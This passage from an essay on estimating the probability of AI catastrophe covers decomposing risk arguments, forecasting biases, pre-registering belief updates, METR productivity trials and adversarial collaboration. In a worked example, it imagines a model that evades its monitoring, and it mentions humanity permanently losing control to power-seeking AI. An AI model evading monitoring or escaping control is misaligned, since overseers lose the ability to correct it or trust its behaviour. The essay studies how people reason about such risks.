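| 6 | 5% | 95% |

Soares makes this criticism of Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He fears that the 5% mostly reflects the choice to treat catastrophe, rather than survival, as the outcome that requires every step to happen. Carlsmith had tried rewording his steps positively, so that step 1 became "it won't be possible to build such systems", and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. But any one of the reworded statements is enough for safety, so the 95% is just the original 5% subtracted from 100%. A real check would list things that survival requires. For illustration, Soares supposes that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%)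 and a competent research culture (60%). The chance of getting all three is 22.5%, which makes the risk 77.5%.

His own total also changed with the number of steps. On a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. On the six-step version he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, for a total of 69%. He thought both totals were too low. Carlsmith's totals for the two versions were 4.6% and 5.1%, but Carlsmith had deliberately made his answers consistent, so the similarity is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't affect him.

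### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague and one of the first people to warn about AI risk, calls this problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance at each. After Trump passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

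Yudkowsky blames three errors for estimates that come out too low. People forget to assume that the earlier stages have already happened, or don't adjust their estimates enough when they try. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. He adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. A motivated pessimist can likewise make survival look unlikely by listing more conditions for it.

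The error about earlier stages can be large. Suppose the researcher thinks there is an even chance that the world is careless about AI, in which case each of six steps to catastrophe is 90% likely, and an even chance that it is careful, in which case each is 30% likely. Taken alone, every step is 60% likely, and multiplying gives 5%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶ = 27%

Each step that happens is evidence that the world is careless, so the probabilities she multiplies should rise along the chain: 60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%. The same reasoning applies to lists of conditions for survival. If competence helps with all of them, the chance of meeting all six rises from 5% to 27%, and the risk falls from 95% to 73%. Soares accepts that his conditions are linked in this way, and says his survival estimate can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

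Other routes to survival matter just as much. Carlsmith replied to Soares that humanity has some chance of surviving even if not all three conditions in the illustration hold. Suppose the researcher puts survival at 95% if all three hold, 70% if two hold, 40% if one holds and 10% if none does. If the conditions are independent, these four cases have chances of 22.5%, 45%, 27.5% and 5%, so survival comes to 64% and the risk to 36%. That is less than half her earlier estimate, which treated all three conditions as necessary.

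The Trump example does not show that decomposition is a bad method, because one surprising election is very little evidence. *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Silver's low starting figure may have been reasonable and that his mistake was more likely in the last two stages. Kaufman, whose estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) Yudkowsky had also criticised, replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps. He wanted to see many more examples before calling the approach a fallacy. A former Good Judgment Project volunteer, quoted in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, recalled that the top forecasters used decomposition all the time.

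Some outcomes do need many things to happen. Carlsmith's example is the prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Treating these events as one step would hide how unlikely the prediction is. He advises splitting an argument only where it has separate parts, and making any shared cause, such as the world's carelessness, its own step.

### What psychologists have found

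Left to their intuition, people tend to make the opposite mistake and find detailed stories too likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called one form of this the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. In 1982 they asked professional forecasters at a conference about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The first group's average was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%, although the second event can't happen without the first. A vivid account of AI taking over, or of humanity getting through safely, could mislead in the same way.

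Maya Bar-Hillel found in 1973 that people also misjudge chains of simple events. Most preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) to betting on one red marble from a bag that was half red. They also preferred that single draw to a bet on at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red (a 52% chance). People therefore overrate plans in which everything must go right and underrate the chance that at least one thing goes wrong. This is a reason to multiply the probabilities of the steps rather than guess the overall probability.

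Splitting an outcome into alternatives has the reverse effect of splitting it into steps. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, on which people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning how strong the evidence for it feels, and the judged probability of A against B is

support for A / (support for A + support for B)

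Spelling out what a description includes, which Tversky and Koehler called "unpacking" it, brings more reasons to mind and so tends to make what it describes seem more likely. In one of their experiments, students put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58%. Other students, who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, gave estimates that added up to 73%.

For AI, suppose "catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" a support of 9, which gives 10%. If listing loss of control, engineered viruses and automated war raises the support for catastrophe to 1.7, the estimate becomes 1.7 / 10.7, or 16%. If the person instead lists the ways things could go well, and this raises the support for "no catastrophe" from 9 to 14, the estimate falls to 1 / 15, or 7%. Researchers who catalogue failures do the first kind of unpacking as part of their daily work.

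Experiments on whether decomposition improves accuracy have had mixed results. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong (1994) had 280 people estimate ten quantities, some directly and some by multiplying parts. Decomposition helped when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, and often made estimates worse otherwise. They tested amounts that anyone could look up, not the probabilities of future events, so the benefit may not extend to AI catastrophe, even though its probability seems similarly extreme and uncertain. In 1993 Max Henrion and colleagues asked people for probability distributions over uncertain quantities and found that decomposition improved neither accuracy nor calibration.

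The closest thing to a test on AI risk comes from superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report. By May 2023, the product of their median estimates for the six steps was about 0.2%, while their median estimate for the whole argument was 1%. Multiplying medians can give a different result from taking the median of each person's product, but a fivefold gap suggests that many of them did not believe their own estimates for the steps. We don't yet know which figure is closer to the truth.

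### Percentages or "1 in X"

The answer format can matter far more than the number of steps. The public's estimates of extinction risk differed a million-fold between percentages and odds of "1 in X", the same ratio as between 5% and one in 20 million. Even if the examples in the odds version caused the gap, its size suggests that most of these people had no stable probability in mind.

Training in the subject does not remove the problem. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor reported in 2000 that forensic psychologists and psychiatrists were about twice as likely to refuse to discharge a patient when they read the risk of violence as a number of patients out of 100 rather than as a percentage (41% versus 21%).

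Neither format is the right one. Odds have their own weakness, because it is easy to add a zero and cut the estimate tenfold. A researcher can look for an estimate that doesn't depend on format by judging whether the catastrophe seems more likely than familiar chance events, such as throwing a double six (2.8%) or getting ten heads in a row (0.1%).

### Estimating it both ways

The findings suggest a procedure that uses the errors of one form to expose those of the other:

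1. Define the event and the date, and write down an estimate of the whole.
2. Write a short chain of steps to catastrophe, with the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and add something for other routes.
3. List what survival depends on, and estimate the chance of survival when only some of those conditions hold.
4. Write each total both as a percentage and as "1 in X".
5. Find a question on which the totals disagree, and revise the answers with the weakest support.

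For example, the researcher's first guess is 15%. In her chain, she multiplies the chances that dangerous systems exist by 2070 (80%), that developers release unsafe ones (40%) and that humanity permanently loses control of them (25%), which gives 8%. She can think of no other route worth counting. Her list of conditions for survival gave a risk of 36%. Dividing each total by 80% gives two conflicting estimates of the risk once dangerous systems exist, 10% and 45%.

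Now she can look for the mistake. A world that has released unsafe systems is probably a careless one, so she raises the 25% to 50%, and the chain's total becomes 16%. She also decides she was too pessimistic about worlds that meet only some of the conditions, so she raises survival from 70% to 85% where two hold and from 40% to 65% where one does. That brings that risk down to 22%. Her answers now lie between 16% and 22%. She could have made her answers agree by changing only the one she disliked, so she should write down the reason for each change before calculating the new total.

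There is some evidence that reconciling inconsistent probabilities helps. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami found that intelligence analysts' judgments changed when they unpacked the possibilities. Training in a standard method of comparing hypotheses did not make the analysts more accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging across analysts, cut the average error by 61%. Part of that gain came from the averaging, which one person can't do alone.

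### Ranges, Belief and Plausibility

A researcher who ends up between 16% and 22% could report the range. Its average is usually what matters for a decision she has to make today, but its width shows how far new evidence could move her estimate. Suppose one person is sure that the risk is 10%, and another thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, which also averages 10%. Then a safety test gives a result that is four times as probable at a 19% risk as at a 1% risk. The second person now gives 19% an 80% chance and moves to an estimate of 15.4%, while the first stays at 10%.

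In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that ranges and probability distributions still impose a structure that people can rarely justify. He recommends asking experts not only for a probability but also how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not. The strength of the evidence in favour is called "Belief", and 1 minus the strength of the evidence against is called "Plausibility". The gap between the two represents ignorance.

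He illustrates this with a six-sided die on which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, since you know of one star. Plausibility is 4/6, since you know only two faces are blank. A probability based on the three faces you have seen is 1/3.

Someone judging AI risk might put 10% on the evidence for a catastrophe, 30% on the evidence against and 60% on ignorance. Belief is then 10% and Plausibility is 100% − 30% = 70%. Lohn calculates the probability from the evidence alone:

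0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30) = 25%

A person with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance also gets 25%, although this person claims to know almost nothing and the first claims to know a fair amount. A single p(doom) doesn't show that difference. The formula is also very sensitive to small changes in evidence when ignorance is high. If the second person's evidence in favour rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the probability jumps from 25% to 40%.

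Combining people's answers is harder still. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they treat the rest as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, it is about 4%. Lohn acknowledges that rules for combining answers can give strange results, and that people may be less accurate with Belief and Plausibility because they have had less practice using them. His main aim is to make risk easier to think about and communicate. For a researcher working alone, the question about evidence against is probably the most useful part, because it makes her look for that evidence.

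### Is the number worth having?

Harford doubts that swapping p(doom) figures is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. He writes that forecasts often serve as small talk or as bids for attention or a reputation, and that even an accurate one may not help anybody decide. In his example, planners at a mainframe maker carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously considered the question that mattered to the company, which was whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

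This is a good criticism of a figure that comes without steps, like Hubinger's "more than 10%". It is a weaker criticism of Carlsmith's report, because the steps describe what would have to happen and where someone might intervene, and Carlsmith says the specific numbers are not his main point. But the researcher needed numbers, rather than words like "serious risk", to see that she believed both 10% and 45%, even if she never tells anyone what they were.

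## What does writing down predictions in advance prevent?

If a researcher keeps no record of what she expected, almost any news will seem to fit her estimate of AI risk. Pre-registration means recording predictions and methods of analysis before seeing the results. Scientists adopted it to catch errors that also distort beliefs about AI.

### Errors that a written record exposes

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once something has happened, that one expected it all along. In the 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate how likely various results of President Nixon's upcoming visits to China and the Soviet Union were. The students later tended to remember giving higher probabilities to the things they believed had happened. Todd wrote down his 7% forecast for famous mathematical problems, so he can check it instead of relying on memory.

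Researchers can also fool themselves by choosing the analysis after seeing the data. Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes. By the usual standard of statistical significance, each outcome has a 5% chance of showing an effect by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers who then treat that outcome as the one they were testing will report a discovery. They may do so honestly, because a striking result seems obviously important. Someone looking back over a year of AI news has far more than ten measures to choose from, and can usually find a benchmark that rose quickly or one that barely moved.

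Writing down predictions in advance shows when people have moved the goalposts, which means changing what counts as evidence after the evidence arrives. A sceptic may say that AI will matter when it can do a certain task, then call the task easy once AI can do it. A worried person may expect a disaster from each new model and choose a new date each time it doesn't happen. Changing the standard is sometimes right, because people do learn that a task was a poor test, but with a written record they have to give a reason for the change.

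### Fixing the plan before the answer

A scientist who pre-registers a study puts a dated, unchangeable plan on a public website. The plan states the hypothesis, the number of participants, the main outcome, the rules for excluding data and the statistical analysis. Readers can then tell which results the scientist predicted.

In a registered report, a journal's reviewers judge the plan before anyone collects the data, and the journal promises to publish the result whatever it is. Unlike ordinary pre-registration, this also prevents the journal from favoring exciting findings.

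Blind analysis helps when the data already exist. A colleague changes the data to hide the answer, for example by swapping group labels or adding a secret number to every measurement. The analysts decide how to treat odd values and which calculations to run before the colleague reveals the true data. Particle physicists use this method because they often know what earlier experiments found and could unintentionally stop looking for mistakes once they get the same answer.

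Writing down predictions in advance can help a reader guard against the bias that Celniker and Ditto found in how people rate a study's methods. After a colleague blacks out the results of a new safety paper, a researcher could judge how reliable the method is and write down a likelihood ratio for each possible result before looking at the actual results.

### Does registration change results?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8%) did. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

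The change in results coincided with registration, but other things changed too. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute became more involved in designing and running the trials. The outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list suggest that the trials also differed in what they measured. Ten of the 17 early successes were on intermediate signs such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, while 21 of the 25 later trials counted events such as deaths, heart attacks or strokes, which are harder to prevent. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the decline.

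The paper's best evidence comes from the later trials. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main outcome. Investigators could have reported nearly half of these trials as successes if they had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results. This shows how much registration could prevent, but not how often earlier investigators had made that choice after seeing their results.

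The gap is even larger in psychology. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers. The data supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The 96% is implausibly high, because psychologists usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, so only about 80% of such studies should succeed even if every hypothesis were true. But researchers may choose the registered format when they doubt a hypothesis, for instance to repeat a disputed experiment, so the format itself may not explain the whole gap.

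Pre-registration without a review of the plan has a weaker record. Psychology studies with a registered plan tend to have larger samples than similar studies without one, but it is not clear that they report fewer positive results.

Scientists often depart from the plans they pre-register. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked 27 pre-registered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*. Two followed the plan completely, one disclosed every change, and the other 24 had at least one change that the article did not fully disclose. The changes mostly concerned the sample size, the rules for excluding participants and the analysis. Some departures are harmless, as when one team mistakenly recruited 81 children instead of 80 and disclosed it. Another 11 plans were too vague or too hard to find to check. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in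 autism research journals*, four papers (28%) either kept to the plan or disclosed every change.

*High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) reported that new findings replicated at a high rate, and credited methods such as pre-registration. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024. According to the retraction notice, quoted in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica, 2024), the journal found that the team had not pre-registered the analyses behind the title's claim, although the article said it had. The notice also cited "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". The team included the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which campaigns for pre-registration.

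The retraction removes one piece of evidence that the practices work, but it does not show that they fail. That evidence was already weak because the paper had no comparable group of studies done without the practices. Jessica, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, searched the project's public files for the registrations the article claimed and found only a handful. Outsiders could discover the problem because the files were public, but this had not stopped the team from creating it.

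None of these studies tested whether recording predictions about AI makes a person's beliefs more accurate. The case for recording them rests mainly on logic, because a person can use arithmetic to find contradictions between written predictions.

### Stating the updates beforehand

A researcher can pre-register her own beliefs in a few steps:

1. Write down the present credence, with a definition of the event and a date.
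2. List things that anyone could observe by a certain date, and give each a probability.
3. For each one, write the credence she will hold if it happens and the credence she will hold if it doesn't.
4. Average the updated credences, weighting each by the probability of that case.
5. Compare the average with the present credence, and revise if they differ.

The two must match because every world in which the catastrophe happens is either a world with the observable event or a world without it:

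credence now = P(event) × credence if it happens + P(no event) × credence if it doesn't

Suppose the researcher gives a 20% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2070. Her first event is a leading developer withdrawing a model by the end of 2030 because it has evaded its monitoring. She thinks this is 36% likely, and writes that it would raise her estimate to 40%, while its absence would leave her at 20%. The weighted average is 0.36 × 40% + 0.64 × 20% = 27%, which contradicts her current 20%. Her answers allow her estimate to rise but never fall. If she would go to 40% when the event happens, she must either drop to about 9% when it doesn't or raise her estimate today.

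She is less likely to contradict herself if she first estimates how likely each event is in each kind of world. She thinks a withdrawal is 60% likely if the world is heading for catastrophe and 30% likely if it isn't. She thinks her second event, a US law by the end of 2030 that lets a regulator stop a training run, is 25% likely if the world is heading for catastrophe and 50% likely if it isn't. For simplicity, she assumes that the two events are independent within each kind of world.

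The chance of a withdrawal, no law and a catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.09. The chance of a withdrawal, no law and no catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12. A withdrawal without a law is therefore 21% likely, and if it happens, her credence in a catastrophe should be 0.09 / 0.21, or 43%. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Model withdrawn? | Law passed? | Probability | Updated credence | Probability × credence |
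|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 21% | 43% | 9% |
| Yes | Yes | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| No | No | 34% | 18% | 6% |
| No | Yes | 30% | 7% | 2% |
| Total | | 100% | | 20% |

The last column adds up to her present 20%, so the plan is consistent. Under the plan, a withdrawal followed by a law should leave her estimate at 20%, which she might not have guessed in the excitement of the moment. If she thinks a withdrawal would itself prompt Congress to act, she needs a separate probability that the law passes if a model is withdrawn. The numbers in the rows would change, but the total would still be 20%.

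A colleague who starts at 2% can use the same list. A withdrawal without a law triples the odds for both of them, raising the researcher's estimate from 20% to 43% and the colleague's from 2% to 6%. They can agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about the risk.

Passing the check does not make a credence accurate. Someone who commits to staying at 20% whatever happens also passes, though they have at least put in writing that no event on the list would change their mind.

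### Feeling a risk only when it becomes vivid

In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith describes a pattern he noticed in himself and others. A new AI model appears that is about as capable as they expected, but they become much more worried. He treats this as a sign of error, since people who expected the model should already have been that worried.

His main example concerns GPT-6, which was then years away. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She will put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But the danger feels abstract from a distance, so she guesses that a scary model would only move her to 20%, and reports 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. She might then agree that, if the model turns out scary, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if doom comes. She expects the ticket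 to be worth $20 at that point. If GPT-6 does turn out scary, she will value the ticket at $50 and will have lost $20 by her own estimate.

Carlsmith thinks he made a mistake in his 2021 report by giving probabilities that didn't match how worried he expected to be later. The report gave a 65% chance that dangerous AI systems would become possible and a 5% chance of catastrophe, which implied a risk of about 8% if such systems became possible. But when he imagined facing machines that outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant.

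The rule limits how much a person can expect her view to change, but she may still be able to predict the direction. Carlsmith's example is someone 99% sure who won an election, about to open the newspaper. Her confidence will almost certainly rise to 100%, but the small chance that it falls to zero balances this. In another example, which he borrows from the AI researcher Katja Grace, a person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her, so her risk is 8%. A sign will soon appear if there is no waterfall. Most likely there will be no sign and her risk will rise to 10%. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely, but probably safe, can likewise expect to become a little more worried as it approaches, but not five times more worried.

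Nobody should give more than a 1-in-*x* chance that their credence will ever grow *x*-fold. If the chance were higher, the average of their possible future credences would exceed their present one, even if every other outcome took the credence to zero. Someone who puts the chance of AI doom at 0.1% should therefore be at least 90% sure of never reaching 1%. She breaks this rule if she thinks there is a 20% chance that a leading scientific journal will publish the argument for AI risk, and says she would move to 1% if it did. The limit applies equally to people who are nearly certain of doom. Roman Yampolskiy puts doom at 99.99%, which leaves a 0.01% chance of survival, so he should give at most a 1% chance that his credence in doom will ever fall to 99%.

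A person can use arithmetic to find that two of her estimates conflict, but not to decide which one to change. Carlsmith grants that someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise her estimate of the chance of a crash now just because she knows she will panic on the plane. But he usually trusts his future self more, because he will have seen more by then. He applies this to calm as well as fear, so if he meets a powerful AI and finds it less alarming than he expected, he will count that as evidence too.

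Carlsmith's trust in the future self is the weakest part of the essay. Crash statistics show that fear on a plane is a poor guide to the danger, but no statistics exist on whether people judge AI better from a distance or close up. Vivid details also make people overrate a story's probability, as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters did with the invasion of Poland. A researcher whose distant estimate is 18% and whose imagined close-up estimate implies 42% has good reason to report both. Trying to feel the danger is also hard on the person doing it. Carlsmith mentions this, and a reply to him, *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, describes it from experience.

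### The trial that nearly everyone got backwards

In early 2025 METR tested whether AI tools made programmers faster, and collected forecasts before anyone knew the answer (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether to allow AI on each task.

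| Who estimated, and when | Estimated effect of AI on working time |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, before the result | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts, before the result | 38% less |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers were good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts for tasks done with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. But they misjudged how AI would affect their speed, and weeks of using it barely changed their minds. If nobody had timed the tasks, their impression of a 20% gain would have seemed to confirm their forecast of 24%. Writing down a prediction is therefore little use to someone who later scores it from memory or impression.

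The result applied to highly experienced developers working on large, old projects with early-2025 tools, and it soon became outdated. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new recruits 4% less time, with a margin of error from 15% less to 9% more.

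METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The forecasts that developers recorded before each task give some idea of what was missing. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which were the kind they were holding back.

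Suppose the researcher had written in mid-2025 that she would expect faster AI progress if the next trial found a speed-up of at least 20%. The trial found 18%, so under her rule she would not have updated, even though the organisation that ran it believed the true gain was larger. Each entry on her list needs a note of what she will do if the measurement proves unreliable.

### A trigger that had already occurred

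In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and to state in advance how advances in AI would change their estimates. The median expert gave such an epidemic a 0.3% chance in 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

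The two figures, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the trigger occurs, imply that the experts gave the trigger at most a one-in-five chance, because 0.2 × 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. This comparison is rough, since the two medians may come from different people, but most of the experts did expect the trigger only after 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had reached the trigger level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

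By their own answers, the experts should have moved to about 1.5%, but a later survey suggests that opinion in the field did not shift that far. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and superforecasters about a slightly broader event in the same year, and the median was again 0.3%. Many of the respondents may have been different people, so the survey doesn't show that any individual ignored a trigger. Some may also have been counting on safeguards. In the first study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also blocked misuse and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

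The written test may also have been a poor trigger. The same 77 people forecast the results of a laboratory trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting the steps needed to build a virus. The median forecast was that 12% would complete three core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the AI models of mid-2025 gave no detectable help, at about the time they were outscoring virologists on the written test. Anyone who had raised their estimate to 1.5% because of that test had reason to lower it at least part of the way back.

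After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also recorded how the results of a repeat with newer models would change their estimates. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median would be 0.7%.

### Vague triggers and unlisted events

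Few people have published such a list about AI in general. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, published in October 2023 and inspired by Carlsmith's essay, is one example. One entry gave a 70% chance of "major moves" on AI by the US government by the end of 2024, though the writer admitted that "major moves" was vague. Another said that more than ten "significant advances" in alignment research in a year would be a substantial update, and fewer than three a moderate one. But the writer did not define an advance or say how large a "substantial" update was, so the arithmetic check is impossible.

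A usable trigger needs a threshold, a date and a source for checking it. "AI becomes dangerous in biology" has none of these. A better trigger, which a stranger could check, is "a randomised trial published by the end of 2027 finds that novices with AI succeed at least twice as often as those without it". Asking someone who disagrees about AI risk whether the wording is fair will catch loopholes that its author cannot see. It may also identify cruxes, the questions whose answers would change one of their minds.

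The same writer worried that committing to small updates in advance could make it harder to respond properly when something unexpected happened. This is a real danger, because the most important events are often ones that nobody listed. Reviewing the estimate on fixed dates helps, since it doesn't depend on having foreseen the right events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) does this every week with AI models, which also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

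Cotra's deeper objection is that science may be too slow to keep up with AI. Her example is the METR trials, whose design stopped working within a year. In May 2026 she compared science to a court, which ignores rumours and a defendant's shifty manner even though both are weak evidence. Pre-registration and peer review are strict for a similar reason. Scientists have biases and conflicts of interest, and outsiders can verify whether someone followed a rule far more easily than whether they are honest. This strictness makes science reach the truth much more slowly than an ideal reasoner would.

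A person forming her own credence doesn't have to convince anyone else, so she can give some weight to a rumour from a laboratory or an unfinished experiment. She would also be foolish to ignore a disaster because it wasn't on her list. But she has the same biases that led scientists to adopt the rules, and nobody checks her work.

She can keep a second list for surprises, much as a scientist labels an unplanned analysis as exploratory. When something happens that wasn't on her first list, she writes down how probable it was if the risk is high and how probable if it is low, and only then updates her credence. After a year she can read the entries together. If every surprise moved her estimate in the same direction, she has probably been noticing only the ones that point that way.

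## Does working with someone who disagrees change minds?

A researcher who writes down her predictions still chooses which ones to include and how to score them. Someone who holds the opposite view has good reason to look for the mistakes she would miss. Adversarial collaboration makes use of this by having people who disagree run a joint study under rules they agree on in advance.

### How an adversarial collaboration works

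Daniel Kahneman proposed the method because the way psychologists argued frustrated him. He noticed that opponents cited the findings that suited them and ignored the rest, according to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*. His agreement with Gary Klein about when to trust expert intuition came out of such a collaboration. Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock have since promoted the method through the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania. A full collaboration has five steps:

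1. Each side describes the other's view until the other side accepts the description as fair.
2. The two sides work out exactly where they disagree.
3. They design a test that both accept, often with a neutral referee.
4. Before seeing any data, each side says what it expects and which results would move it towards the other.
5. They run the test and publish the results together, whoever turns out to be right.

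*Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom* is an example of the fourth step. Two researchers whose earlier work had caused a dispute teamed up with two of their critics and a referee. The two researchers expected students to support restrictions mainly out of hostility to conservative views. The critics expected students to be motivated by concern about academic standards and harm to vulnerable groups. Both sides pre-registered their predictions, and the two researchers also named 20% as the level of support they would call a problem.

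Psychologists have long disagreed about whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals, whether extremists on both sides do, or whether no group stands out. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) is the work of a team that included people who had published in favour of each answer. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and rated each one independently. The only one that satisfied everybody was how far people shift their beliefs when they see new evidence.

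In two studies of 6,181 Americans, conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about 0.05 standard deviations, a seventh of the preference Hart and colleagues measured for reading things one agrees with. Extremists were also slightly more rigid than moderates. But the team had chosen not to decide in advance how large a difference would have to be to matter. Its members agree on the numbers, but they expect both people who think conservatives are more rigid and people who think the two sides are equally rigid to claim the results as support.

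The collaboration was still useful. Earlier studies had reported much larger differences, and a researcher with 44 measures to choose from can easily pick one that supports her theory. Someone asking whether AI is becoming more dangerous has at least as many to choose from.

Working with someone who disagrees rarely changes people's minds. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Few had abandoned their theory, though many understood better when each side was right. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project and the result better. These answers probably make the method look better than it is, because nobody who had given up on a collaboration replied.

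People who disagree can move closer together when the question is narrow and can be tested quickly. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues addressed a dispute between two camps over whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display more when the faces belong to a minority in their own community. AI models sorted the competing claims and drafted experiments, which the researchers refined and pre-registered. The overestimate was larger in that case, and the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the AI models contributed to the convergence.

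*Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* warns that one or two joint experiments will not settle an argument that has lasted a decade. Disputes about AI risk are older, broader and harder to test. Joint experiments may also miss the main disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of a collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness, notes that a test for which every theory makes a prediction may concern only a side issue.

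### Versions for two people

Few researchers can organise a joint study, but two people can borrow parts of the method in an afternoon.

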